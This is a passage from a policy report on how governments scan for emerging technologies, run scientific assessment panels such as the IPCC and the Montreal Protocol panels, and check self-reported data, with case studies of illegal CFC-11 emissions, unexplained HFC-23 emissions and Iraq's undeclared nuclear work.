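Scanning by the OECD and UNIDIR has been less contentious, probably because less depends on their findings. In the OECD's 2024 framework for governing new technologies, scanning is part of "strategic intelligence", one of the five elements listed earlier. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) shows how this works for AI. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks news reports of harm and is meant to pick up weak signals of new threats. It also has an expert group that discusses what AI may do in the medium and long term and picks out the benefits, risks and solutions it thinks deserve priority.

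An incidents monitor detects a problem only after it has occurred and a journalist has written about it, so it will be late for the developments that a horizon scan is meant to catch. The expert group can look further ahead, but its findings are only advice. The OECD's committee on digital policy approved the paper by written procedure in December 2024, which cleared it for publication but did not commit any government to act.

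UNIDIR's Science and Technology Watchtower brings scientists and diplomats together and publishes technical briefs. In August 2026 it held two sessions alongside talks on the biological weapons treaty, one of them on the design of a scientific advisory body for the treaty (see the next section). Speakers with experience of such bodies said that recording dissent openly in a final report is often more useful than playing it down. Their advice also applies to score sheets like the one above.

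The CBD tied its scan to decisions much more closely than either organisation did. The expert group's findings went to a scientific body and then to a conference that could act on them, so governments had reason both to take the scan seriously and to argue over it.

### How accurate foresight has been

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts check the list in 2002, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. But about 80% of those in computers and communications had, possibly because steady trends in those fields were easy to extend.

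Sutherland's group reviewed its first list after ten years and found that three subjects had grown especially fast: microplastic pollution, laboratory-grown meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Others had developed much less. This is a respectable result, since few people outside marine science were talking about microplastics in 2009. But the group was assessing its own work, and reviewing a list is a better way to find false alarms than missed developments.

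The Delphi method has some experimental support. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. But many of the studies used students answering general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking biologists about the next decade.

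Research on political forecasting is more discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over almost two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tetlock later co-led a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, mostly on questions that would resolve within a year. The team recruited volunteers, trained them and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records, and in this way beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

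In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, make forecasts over much longer horizons and exchange arguments for months. The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. When the institute checked the questions that had come due by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

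Forecasting tournaments test only part of what scanners do, because the organisers supply the questions. Scanners have to think of the questions themselves, and nobody has a good measure of how often they fail to. The evidence on likelihood and timing is clearer, and it suggests that governments should not give much weight to scores for developments more than a few years away. A scanner's list can still help a government decide what to watch, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a subject is safe to ignore.

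### Why governments ignore or resist scans

A scan is easy to ignore if nobody has to respond to it. Balzer designed the six workshops partly to address this, by ending with specific steps towards the preferred future. A first trial, on the wider effects of a nuclear strike, produced proposals such as regional stockpiles, seed banks and crops that tolerate ultraviolet light. The organisers have been presenting these to the British Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence. Balzer, who designed the method, reports that this is influencing the government's planning exercises but names no policy that has changed.

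Finland's government submits a report on the future once in each parliamentary term, and a standing committee of parliament has a duty to reply. This guarantees a debate, although it is hard to trace particular laws to it. The CBD's parties also had to respond to their scan, because it was on the conference agenda, but they spent the time arguing about whether to keep scanning. A duty to reply probably works better if it covers each subject the scan lists, sets a deadline, and allows "no action, for these reasons" as an answer.

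Scans also tend to favour subjects that are already widely discussed, because experts read the same journals and hear about the same start-ups. The CBD's five areas for 2026, for example, included artificial intelligence, which was already well known. Listing it may still have been sensible, because monitoring a known technology is useful, but it leaves less time for unfamiliar ones.

Sutherland's scan is designed to correct for this by scoring novelty and asking participants whether they had already heard of an idea. The microplastics example suggests that the correction can work. But it cannot do much about who takes part, and a group made up mostly of researchers from rich countries will miss things that farmers or fishers elsewhere would notice. IIFB's proposal for a sixth area was partly a complaint of this kind.

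The hardest problem at the CBD has been that many governments see naming a technology as the first step towards restricting it. They have some reason to, because in 2000 the parties recommended against field trials of seeds engineered to be sterile, and in 2010 they asked governments to hold off on large-scale climate engineering that might affect biodiversity. Supporters of scanning often link it to restriction themselves. Third World Network, the campaign group for which Lim writes, bases its case for horizon scanning on the precautionary approach and wants every application of synthetic biology assessed before use.

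Developers, by contrast, oppose more scanning. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argues that countries need the capacity to research and benefit from these technologies "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". Both groups have a stake in the outcome. The developers are right that a country without laboratories or regulators can do little with a list of risks, but that is a reason to fund both capacity and scanning. A country about to adopt a technology needs early information about it more than most countries do.

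In 2024 the parties tried to ease the dispute over scanning by balancing the work, asking the experts about benefits too and adding the plan for building skills. The plan moved forward, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) lists recommendations on synthetic biology from both the scientific body and the body that oversees implementation. But Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28*, an account by a project developing gene-drive mosquitoes, describes delegates still divided over precaution and horizon scanning after five days of talks.

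RAND's Risk Index Observatory, one of the tools presented at UNIDIR's August sessions, takes a narrower approach. It grades AI-based biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, by risk. RAND aims to flag the most dangerous capabilities early without blanket restrictions on responsible research. A government that fears for its whole biotechnology industry may find a grade for one program easier to accept than a heading such as "synthetic biology", but no treaty body has yet tested this.

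## Setting up a body to assess the science

Before governments tighten a rule on something a horizon scan has found, they usually want to know how strong the evidence of harm is, whether a substitute exists and what it would cost. An assessment panel answers questions like these. Its members usually do no new research, but review published work, and sometimes information from companies, and report their conclusions.

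The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has had three assessment panels since 1989. One covers the science of the atmosphere, one the effects of ozone loss on people, crops and ecosystems, and one the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals responsible. Climate negotiators rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such body, but its parties have been trying to design one since 2022. They have argued over much the same choices the founders of the older bodies faced.

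### Who asks the questions and who answers them

The Montreal Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years so that the parties can judge whether their controls are adequate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) describes the cycle. The three panels each finish a report, and their co-chairs combine the findings in a synthesis the following year. The parties then set the subjects and deadline for the next round in its terms of reference. The panels have completed nine rounds since 1991, and the tenth is due at the end of 2026. The parties also give the technology panel extra jobs, such as judging requests for exemptions.

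A panel's terms of reference partly determine its findings. In 2026 the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion in 2027–2029 from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for the switch to safer chemicals. The American delegation complained that the panel was costing "maximalist" scenarios, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The panel replied that its terms of reference required it to work from each country's official baseline, regardless of what the country actually consumed. It conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it.

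Governments also nominate and appoint the members of the technology panel, and aim for about half to come from developing countries. The panel has five technical committees, each covering an industry sector that uses the controlled chemicals. The Secretariat's figures for 2026 show how close each group is to an even split.

| Panel or committee | Members | From developing countries |
|---|---|---|
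| Scientific assessment | 66 | 6 |
| Environmental effects | 32 | 6 |
| Technology and economics | 19 | 9 |
| Foams | 17 | 7 |
| Fire suppression | 18 | 9 |
| Medical and chemicals | 36 | 14 |
| Methyl bromide (a fumigant) | 14 | 7 |
| Refrigeration | 38 | 16 |

The figure for the scientific panel is based on attendance at its main review meeting, where the protocol's budget pays for only six experts from developing countries, but the contrast between the panels is still large. The technology panel is the only one of the three whose composition the parties have regulated, and it is also the most balanced. A quota for the scientific panel would be harder to fill because atmospheric science is concentrated in rich countries.

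Both the IPCC and the chemical weapons organisation's board separate nomination from selection. Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. States nominate candidates for the 25-member chemical weapons board, and the organisation's director-general appoints the members. They serve as individuals for three-year terms, with no more than two terms in a row. A government can therefore nominate a loyal official but can't be sure that person will be chosen.

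### Whether governments approve the text

The ozone scientists decide their own conclusions. In the last year of an assessment, the scientific panel's co-chairs, steering committee and lead authors meet with invited reviewers and agree on the summary for policymakers. Governments can question the result and ask for more work, as they did with the funding estimate, but they do not edit it.

The process for approving IPCC summaries is much more political. Delegates from the panel's 195 member governments meet with the authors for a week or more to review the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if no government objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting them.

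Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the findings. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, saw this in the first global stocktake under the Paris Agreement, which ended in Dubai in 2023. He told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that IPCC authors attended the workshops, pushed back when countries disputed the evidence, and were able to "anchor the fact that the world hasn't done enough".

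The drawback is that governments can remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they removed charts showing emissions by country income group from the summary on cutting emissions. The charts remained in the full report, which few ministers read. This loss matters, but it is tolerable because anyone can compare the summary with the full report. A panel that published only government-approved text would be much easier to silence.

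### How often it reports

IPCC cycles have grown longer. The first took less than two years from the opening session to the final synthesis report, the fifth more than six and a half, and the sixth almost seven and a half. The pandemic and a record number of extra reports helped lengthen the sixth. The seventh began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is due by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7*.

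Governments have still not agreed when the three main reports of the IPCC's current cycle should appear. The reports cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Governments have failed to set dates at six sessions in a row, although agreeing on them never took more than two years in earlier cycles. By March 2026 the dispute had spread to the IPCC's procedures and even to routine progress reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

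The IPCC's member governments disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends in November 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained after a week of talks in Addis Ababa in October. Two would finish every report by September or October 2028. The other two would delay the report on cutting emissions until February or July 2029, and one of these would also delay the report on impacts until April 2029.

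Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all the IPCC's reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that reviewers need longer and that a slower schedule would let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, has argued that researchers in developing countries would not have time to complete and publish their studies before the cut-off. The French government has complained of attempts to delay the reports arbitrarily.

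Kari De Pryck, a lecturer at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments about inclusion are legitimate. That seems fair. An oil exporter gains from a late report whatever reasons it gives, and Kenyan scientists do find it harder to get published. But the small islands also have few researchers of their own, and they want the reports early.

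On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had said governments had to decide before the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready in time. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

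The Montreal Protocol's drafters avoided this fight by writing a four-year interval for ozone assessments into the treaty, so nobody can delay one indefinitely by refusing to agree on a date. The IPCC is older than the climate treaty and legally separate from it, so Saudi Arabia could argue that the IPCC has a broader job than supplying the stocktake and should not compress its work to fit the stocktake's schedule.

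An industry can change a lot in four years, so the ozone panels also send the parties a progress report every year. In November 2026 the parties cut back some of this work. The committees on methyl bromide and foams now have to report only every two years unless the parties ask for something sooner, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Some technical committees will meet in person less often. The technology panel will present its progress report online, and the parties' mid-year working group will try a four-day meeting in 2027 instead of five days. The parties also restructured the committee on medical uses and chemicals. Three years earlier, they had asked the technology panel for options on how to organise itself (InforMEA, *Decision XXXV/20*).

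The parties made these cuts mainly because the trust fund that pays for the protocol's meetings would otherwise fall below its required reserve by 2031. The cuts were mild compared with another option the Secretariat had described, under which the panels might write progress reports only once every four years. Fewer reports on methyl bromide will probably do little harm, because most of its controlled uses have ended. The move online is riskier. The Secretariat warned that online meetings are bad for intricate debate and sensitive discussions, which are a large part of what the committees meet for.

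The chemical weapons body keeps up with fast-changing science differently. Its board reports before each five-yearly review conference. Between conferences, the director-general can create a temporary working group, which brings in outside specialists to study one subject for about two years and then disbands. Earlier groups studied the overlap between chemistry and biology, verification, and methods for investigating attacks, and a more recent one studied artificial intelligence. The states do not have to vote on each new group, so one can start soon after a problem appears. The group's advice goes to the director-general, who passes it with comments to governments, which are free to ignore it.

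### Issues that nobody asked about

A panel that answers only the questions it receives will miss whatever governments have overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. The ozone panels can raise new developments and emerging issues in their annual reports to the parties without being asked. However, a study of what to do about a problem usually requires a decision by the parties.

The scientific panel has described nitrous oxide's effect on the ozone layer in successive assessments, but a study of how to control the gas would lead governments into a dispute about farming, because much of the nitrous oxide that people cause comes from fertiliser. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the scientific and technology panels for more work on the gas, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance that the Montreal Protocol does not control. Lesotho withdrew the proposal by the end of the week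 but said it might try again.

Secrecy also limits what a panel can achieve on its own initiative. Before the 2013 review conference, the chemical weapons board brought up Novichoks without being asked. A former Soviet scientist had described this family of nerve agents in a book, but the board wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and states added these agents to the treaty's lists in 2019. German newspapers reported after the attack that Western intelligence services had obtained a sample in the 1990s, so some of the governments the board advised apparently knew more than it did and had not told it.

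### Experts from industry

Many members of the ozone technical committees have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals the committees assess. Industry also provides space for some of the meetings. In 2025 the refrigeration committee met at Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling equipment, and later as a guest of Midea, a Chinese appliance manufacturer. In 2024 a European association of producers of foam ingredients lent the foams committee a room.

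Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), treats the industry experts as one of the main reasons for the regime's success. Company engineers knew which substitutes worked, and outsiders had no other way to find out. Companies sent good people because they wanted to learn about the alternatives. The makers of a chemical sat alongside its users and the sellers of rival products, who could tell when somebody was exaggerating how hard it would be to give up.

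This arrangement works only if companies in the industry have conflicting interests. If a few companies hold all the technical knowledge and every one of them would lose from a new control, nobody involved has a reason to correct them. It also helps that the ozone regime has separate panels for the harm and the remedy, so a refrigeration engineer can advise on coolants without helping to judge how fast the ozone layer is recovering.

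### Who pays

The ozone experts volunteer their time. Each year from 2022 to 2025, their meetings and the travel of members from developing countries accounted for 4% to 6% of the trust fund's costs. In 2025 the fund spent about $22,000 on venues and catering and $316,000 on 78 trips. Projects funded by the European Union paid for some members from richer countries.

Relying on volunteers keeps the cost of eight expert bodies very low, but it favours people whose employers will let them volunteer. Paying for travel helps someone with a university post in Nairobi take part, but not someone who would have to give up paid work to write a chapter.

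The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions from governments. Its budget came under significant pressure after the United States withdrew, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Governments must also agree on the budget by consensus, but they failed to in October, at the session where the timetable talks also collapsed. For seven weeks nobody knew whether the panel could work in 2027. A panel meant to survive political quarrels should have funding for several years at a time, preferably for a whole assessment cycle.

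### A panel for biological weapons

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decided in 2022 that the treaty should have a mechanism to review science and technology, but they did not create one then. They set up a working group on strengthening the convention and asked it to recommend how the mechanism should work. The group's seven topics also included verification, national laws and another new mechanism, which would help countries share the peaceful benefits of biology.

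The working group works by consensus and had sixty days of negotiation over four years. Progress was slow until the end. According to researcher Richard Guthrie's monitoring service, CBW Events, delegates had formally agreed on about half of the draft report when the seventh session closed in December 2025. In February 2026 they had agreed on 75% of the text, at least informally, and by late August on 93.5%. These agreements are provisional, because delegations can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

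The draft provides for a large Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee of experts, and working groups that exist "for a specific time", much like those of the chemical weapons body. According to CBW Events, delegates agreed in February that the parties' regular dues would fund the experts on the Reporting Committee, and that a mix of dues and voluntary contributions could pay for the temporary groups. Funding the committee from dues protects the core of the work if a donor loses interest.

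CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates disagreed on the second day of the August talks about how often the experts should report. Some wanted timely annual reports for the parties to consider, and others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider any reports. On 19 August negotiators provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties each year and that the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

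The delegations did not resolve how to choose the experts. They had not agreed on the draft's wording on geography and gender. Niger proposed that the membership should reflect "equitable geographical representation", in wording meant to guarantee that result rather than just an effort to reach it. Many delegations supported this, and only the United States declined to join a consensus.

Delegations had also not settled how to handle conflicts of interest. They have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. But nobody could say what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict, or whether the government that nominated the expert would share the blame. Some feared that declarations would be ineffective without penalties. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as an adviser, replies that experts take them seriously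 because they can lose their reputation and future funding over a false one. This is probably true of a university scientist with a public career, but it is less reassuring about someone who works in a state laboratory and answers to the government that nominated them.

The largest disagreement is over whether the new bodies would need consensus to act. The chair, Frederico Meyer, set the question aside on the first day so that other work could continue. Supporters regard consensus as the foundation of multilateral work. Opponents said at the February talks that it gives every state a veto, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Delegations at those talks disagreed about how to create a temporary working group and whether a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline, should be enough.

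The effect of the consensus rule would depend heavily on which decisions it covered. The parties can hardly avoid needing consensus to create the mechanism, since the working group has no other way to decide. Requiring consensus on the wording of each report would be much worse, because a state that was hiding a weapons programme could delete the passage that pointed to it. Requiring it to start a temporary group would be almost as damaging, since a state could then prevent a subject from being studied. The chemical weapons treaty leaves that decision to its director-general, but the biological weapons treaty has only a small support unit and no comparable official.

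Most delegations support the package. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the American positions in August show that they were not the only obstacle. Agreement has also been harder because delegates drafted the science and cooperation mechanisms to mirror each other, so an argument about export licences or donors' rights can hold up a science panel that has nothing to do with either. Turnover has added to the difficulty, since diplomats change posts every few years. Specialists spent considerable effort before the 2022 conference teaching delegates how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 perhaps a handful of those delegates were still attending.

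The working group's final session is due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties hold their annual meeting the following week. Meyer has suggested drafting the decisions so that the 2027 review conference can put them into effect immediately. Otherwise some might have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already quietly asking whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

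### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson drew together several years of case studies and concluded that an assessment influences policy when its potential users see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. A relevant assessment answers a question that its users face, in time for them to act. A credible one has sound evidence and competent authors. A legitimate one comes from a process that its users consider fair and that takes their interests and views into account. Audiences may judge the same report differently, so one that satisfies scientists in Boulder may not seem legitimate in Delhi.

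Frank Biermann found that Indian experts and officials distrusted early global assessments partly because so few Indians had helped to write them. The IPCC has since widened participation, and each of its working groups now has a co-chair from a developing country. A 2005 study of farmers in Zimbabwe by Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata comes closer to testing whether participation matters. Farmers who had discussed seasonal rainfall forecasts at workshops were more likely to act on them than farmers who had heard the forecasts in other ways. This is useful evidence for participation, but it may apply less to foreign ministries, which have much more to negotiate over than a farmer deciding when to plant maize.

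The case studies support the criteria less strongly than they appear to. Researchers usually asked people about an assessment after its success or failure was known, and people who have acted on a report are likely to remember it as credible. No study has randomly assigned governments to panels of different quality. Meeting one criterion can also make another harder to meet, and the criteria give a designer no basis for choosing between them. Slower timetables for the IPCC might make its reports more legitimate in Nairobi, but would make at least one of them, and perhaps two, irrelevant to the 2028 stocktake.

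Even a panel with all three qualities cannot overcome conflicting interests among countries. Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment has received credit for informing the temperature goals in the Paris Agreement. But Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that faster reports would not alter the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics. The ozone technology panel has decades of experience, members from both rich and poor countries, and a direct commission from the parties. Yet in November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund, barely half the lowest estimate the panel gave in May, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years.

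## Checking what states and companies report

Expert panels depend on data that others collect, much of it from the governments and companies that the rules restrict. Every party to the Montreal Protocol reports each year how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported. Companies supply the figures, national officials add them up, and the Ozone Secretariat compiles the totals.

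Self-reported data is cheap to collect, and often there is no other source, since only a company knows what each of its plants produced. But a company making a banned chemical will leave it off the form, and its government may not know or may not want to know. Independent measurements come from people outside the company or government, such as scientists who sample the air or inspectors who wipe machines for traces of uranium.

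Measurements can show that a report is wrong without showing why. A gas in the air may have leaked from an old refrigerator or from a new factory. To tell which, scientists need to know how much of it the industry made in the past, which they learn from reports. A review therefore needs both measurements and reports, and reviewers often learn most when the two don't match.

### The return of CFC-11

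Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The parties agreed to end nearly all production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old buildings and refrigerators still contain foam that leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to shrink but continue for decades.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that emissions had risen. They used readings from stations far from any factory, where the air is well mixed. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast.

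A simple mass balance turns these readings into emissions. According to the Associated Press (2018), nature removes about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, which corresponds to a lifetime of about 50 years. If nobody emitted any, the stock in the air would shrink by that 2%. In fact it shrinks more slowly, and emissions make up the difference:

emissions = amount removed − fall in the stock

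The table shows this calculation with approximate concentrations. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year in the first period and about 1.0 in the second.

| | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (parts per trillion) | 247 | 231 |
| Stock in the air (thousand tonnes) | 5,930 | 5,540 |
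| Removed each year, at 2% (thousand tonnes) | 119 | 111 |
| Fall in the stock each year (thousand tonnes) | 50 | 24 |
| Emissions each year (thousand tonnes) | 69 | 87 |

This rough calculation gives an increase of 18,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues used a more careful model and estimated an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

Nobody knows the exact lifetime of CFC-11. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* names this uncertainty as one of the two main obstacles to measuring illegal emissions, along with the unknown leak rate of old equipment. But an error in the lifetime affects both columns of the table almost equally. With a lifetime of 58 years, each total drops by about 15,000 to 16,000 tonnes, while the increase changes by only about 1,000 tonnes. Scientists could therefore be much more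 certain that emissions had risen than of how large they were.

They still had to rule out other explanations. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there could also slow the decline. Montzka's team found that such a change might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but two other observations suggested that emissions really had risen. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if someone in the industrial north were releasing more. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 had also begun to carry extra amounts of other industrial chemicals. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to suddenly start leaking much faster. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* concludes that only new production in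 breach of the protocol could explain the rise.

Remote stations can show that someone is emitting a gas, but not where. To locate the source, scientists need stations close enough to industrial regions to pick up bursts of the gas when the wind blows from them. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two such stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They used weather models to trace where the air in each reading had come from, then worked out which pattern of emissions best fitted the readings. They found that annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

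*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the region's share of the global increase at around 60%. It also reports that emissions of two related chemicals, which can escape when a factory makes CFC-11, had been high there. This suggests that companies in the region were producing CFC-11 as well as using it.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. China then inspected foam makers, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of them.

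| When | What happened | Years since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | Emissions start to rise | 0 |
| May 2018 | Scientists publish the discovery | 5 |
| July 2018 | Campaigners identify foam makers using the gas | 5 |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace much of the rise to eastern China | 6 |
| 2019 | Global emissions fall back to roughly their earlier level | 6 |
| February 2021 | Scientists publish evidence of the fall | 8 |

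The illegal producers had five years before anyone exposed them, which is slow for a regulator, although *Unfinished business* calls the detection quick and it was by the standards of atmospheric science. Once the evidence was public, emissions fell within about a year and a half.

EFCTC, which represents European makers of fluorocarbons, argued in 2018 that the extra gas added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect ozone recovery even if the emissions continued. An industry group has reason to play down such a problem, but a few years of these emissions probably did limited damage. The greater danger was that other producers would see that cheating worked and copy it.

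Nobody has accounted for the whole rise. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) says scientists found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. They could not tell whether all of the unexpected emissions had stopped, because of gaps in the station network and uncertainty about old equipment.

### The unexplained HFC-23

The same methods have exposed a larger gap for another gas, HFC-23, that nobody has yet closed. HFC-23 is mostly a waste product from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for non-stick plastics. HFC-23 does little harm to the ozone layer but a great deal to the climate. IISD gives its lifetime as 222 years and its warming effect over a century as 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy the waste gas from factories that make HCFC-22 "to the extent practicable".

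The mass balance is even simpler for HFC-23 than for CFC-11, because so little HFC-23 breaks down. In 2023 its concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, equivalent to about 12,000 tonnes. Natural processes also removed about 2,000 tonnes, so emissions must have been about 14,000 tonnes. This is close to the 14,200 tonnes that Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) calculated for the ozone scientists' panel in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*.

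The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) sets these measurements beside the reports for 2024.

| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Waste gas that factories reported producing | 23,809 |
| Emissions that they reported | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500–2,500 |
| Emissions inferred from the air | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

According to the reports, the factories kept about 96% of the HFC-23 out of the air. But the measurements imply at least 10,000 tonnes more emissions than all known sources can explain. That amount warms the climate about as much as 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what the Netherlands emits in a year.

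Reported and measured emissions of the gas agreed well for two decades before 2015. During part of that time, a UN carbon-credit scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, paid factories in developing countries to destroy the gas and had the destruction verified. Then a few developing countries began to report destroying far more of it, which should have reduced emissions. Measured emissions rose instead, and by 2018 the gap between reported and measured emissions was about 15,000 tonnes.

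This timing suggests that some factories destroy less than they report. The 2025 report by Montzka and colleagues does not draw that conclusion, and leaves open the possibility of an unknown or underestimated source. But the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has looked for other sources and found none large enough, so overstated destruction now seems the more likely explanation. Some of the reported destruction must be real, because the total reported is larger than the gap.

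Readings from Gosan indicate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference accounts for some 40% of the global gap. China also produced 79% of the waste gas that countries reported that year, so it is likely to have contributed to the problem. Other countries' figures also look wrong. South Korea's measured emissions were 230 tonnes, but it reported fewer than ten to the Ozone Secretariat. Seven countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes but had reported about 20 to the UN climate convention. Australia had reported more than the instruments measured.

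Some of these mismatches may come from poor estimates or from sources the forms do not cover. The technology panel cannot tell, because parties do not describe their methods in enough detail to show whether they all count the same things. It also found large, unexplained differences in average emissions per factory.

### Voluntary data and missing stations

The 2025 report could attribute only 43% of global HFC-23 emissions to particular regions. It had no recent estimates based on air measurements for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. India has reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 factories for every year since 2021, and scientists have had no measurements to check those reports.

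The parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed the gap in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision that encourages countries to share emissions data derived from air measurements, along with any related analysis, but sharing remains voluntary. The decision also asks the scientific panel for more work. This was the fifth annual meeting in a row to take a decision on information about the gas, and none of the five decisions has required a country to explain the difference between its report and the measurements.

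New stations in the right places would help more than another report. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the parties agreed in 2024 to evaluate possible sites and in 2025 to continue doing so. By July 2026 they were discussing pilot sites, but in Kigali they could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and they adopted no decision. They had also been negotiating who would govern and pay for the stations, who would share the data and who would be liable if something went wrong.

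Some of these problems are financial or legal. A government may also hesitate to host an instrument that could produce evidence against its own industry or a neighbour's. Most of the stations under discussion would be in the global South, where the network is sparsest.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September 2026 that the global network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). This will make it harder for scientists to tell whether the treaty is achieving its purpose. They will also find it harder to learn who is breaking the treaty without new stations to help locate emissions of industrial gases. Satellites cannot fully replace either kind of station, and WMO warned in 2022 that several satellite instruments that observe the stratosphere would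 retire within a few years.

### The sites that Iraq did not declare

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 how much they could miss by checking only what a country reported. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had mostly tested whether declarations were correct, by counting and measuring nuclear material at declared sites and comparing the results with the operator's records. They had little means of testing whether the declarations were complete.

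Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and regularly passed these inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. It did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a complex that the inspectors visited. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying off enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

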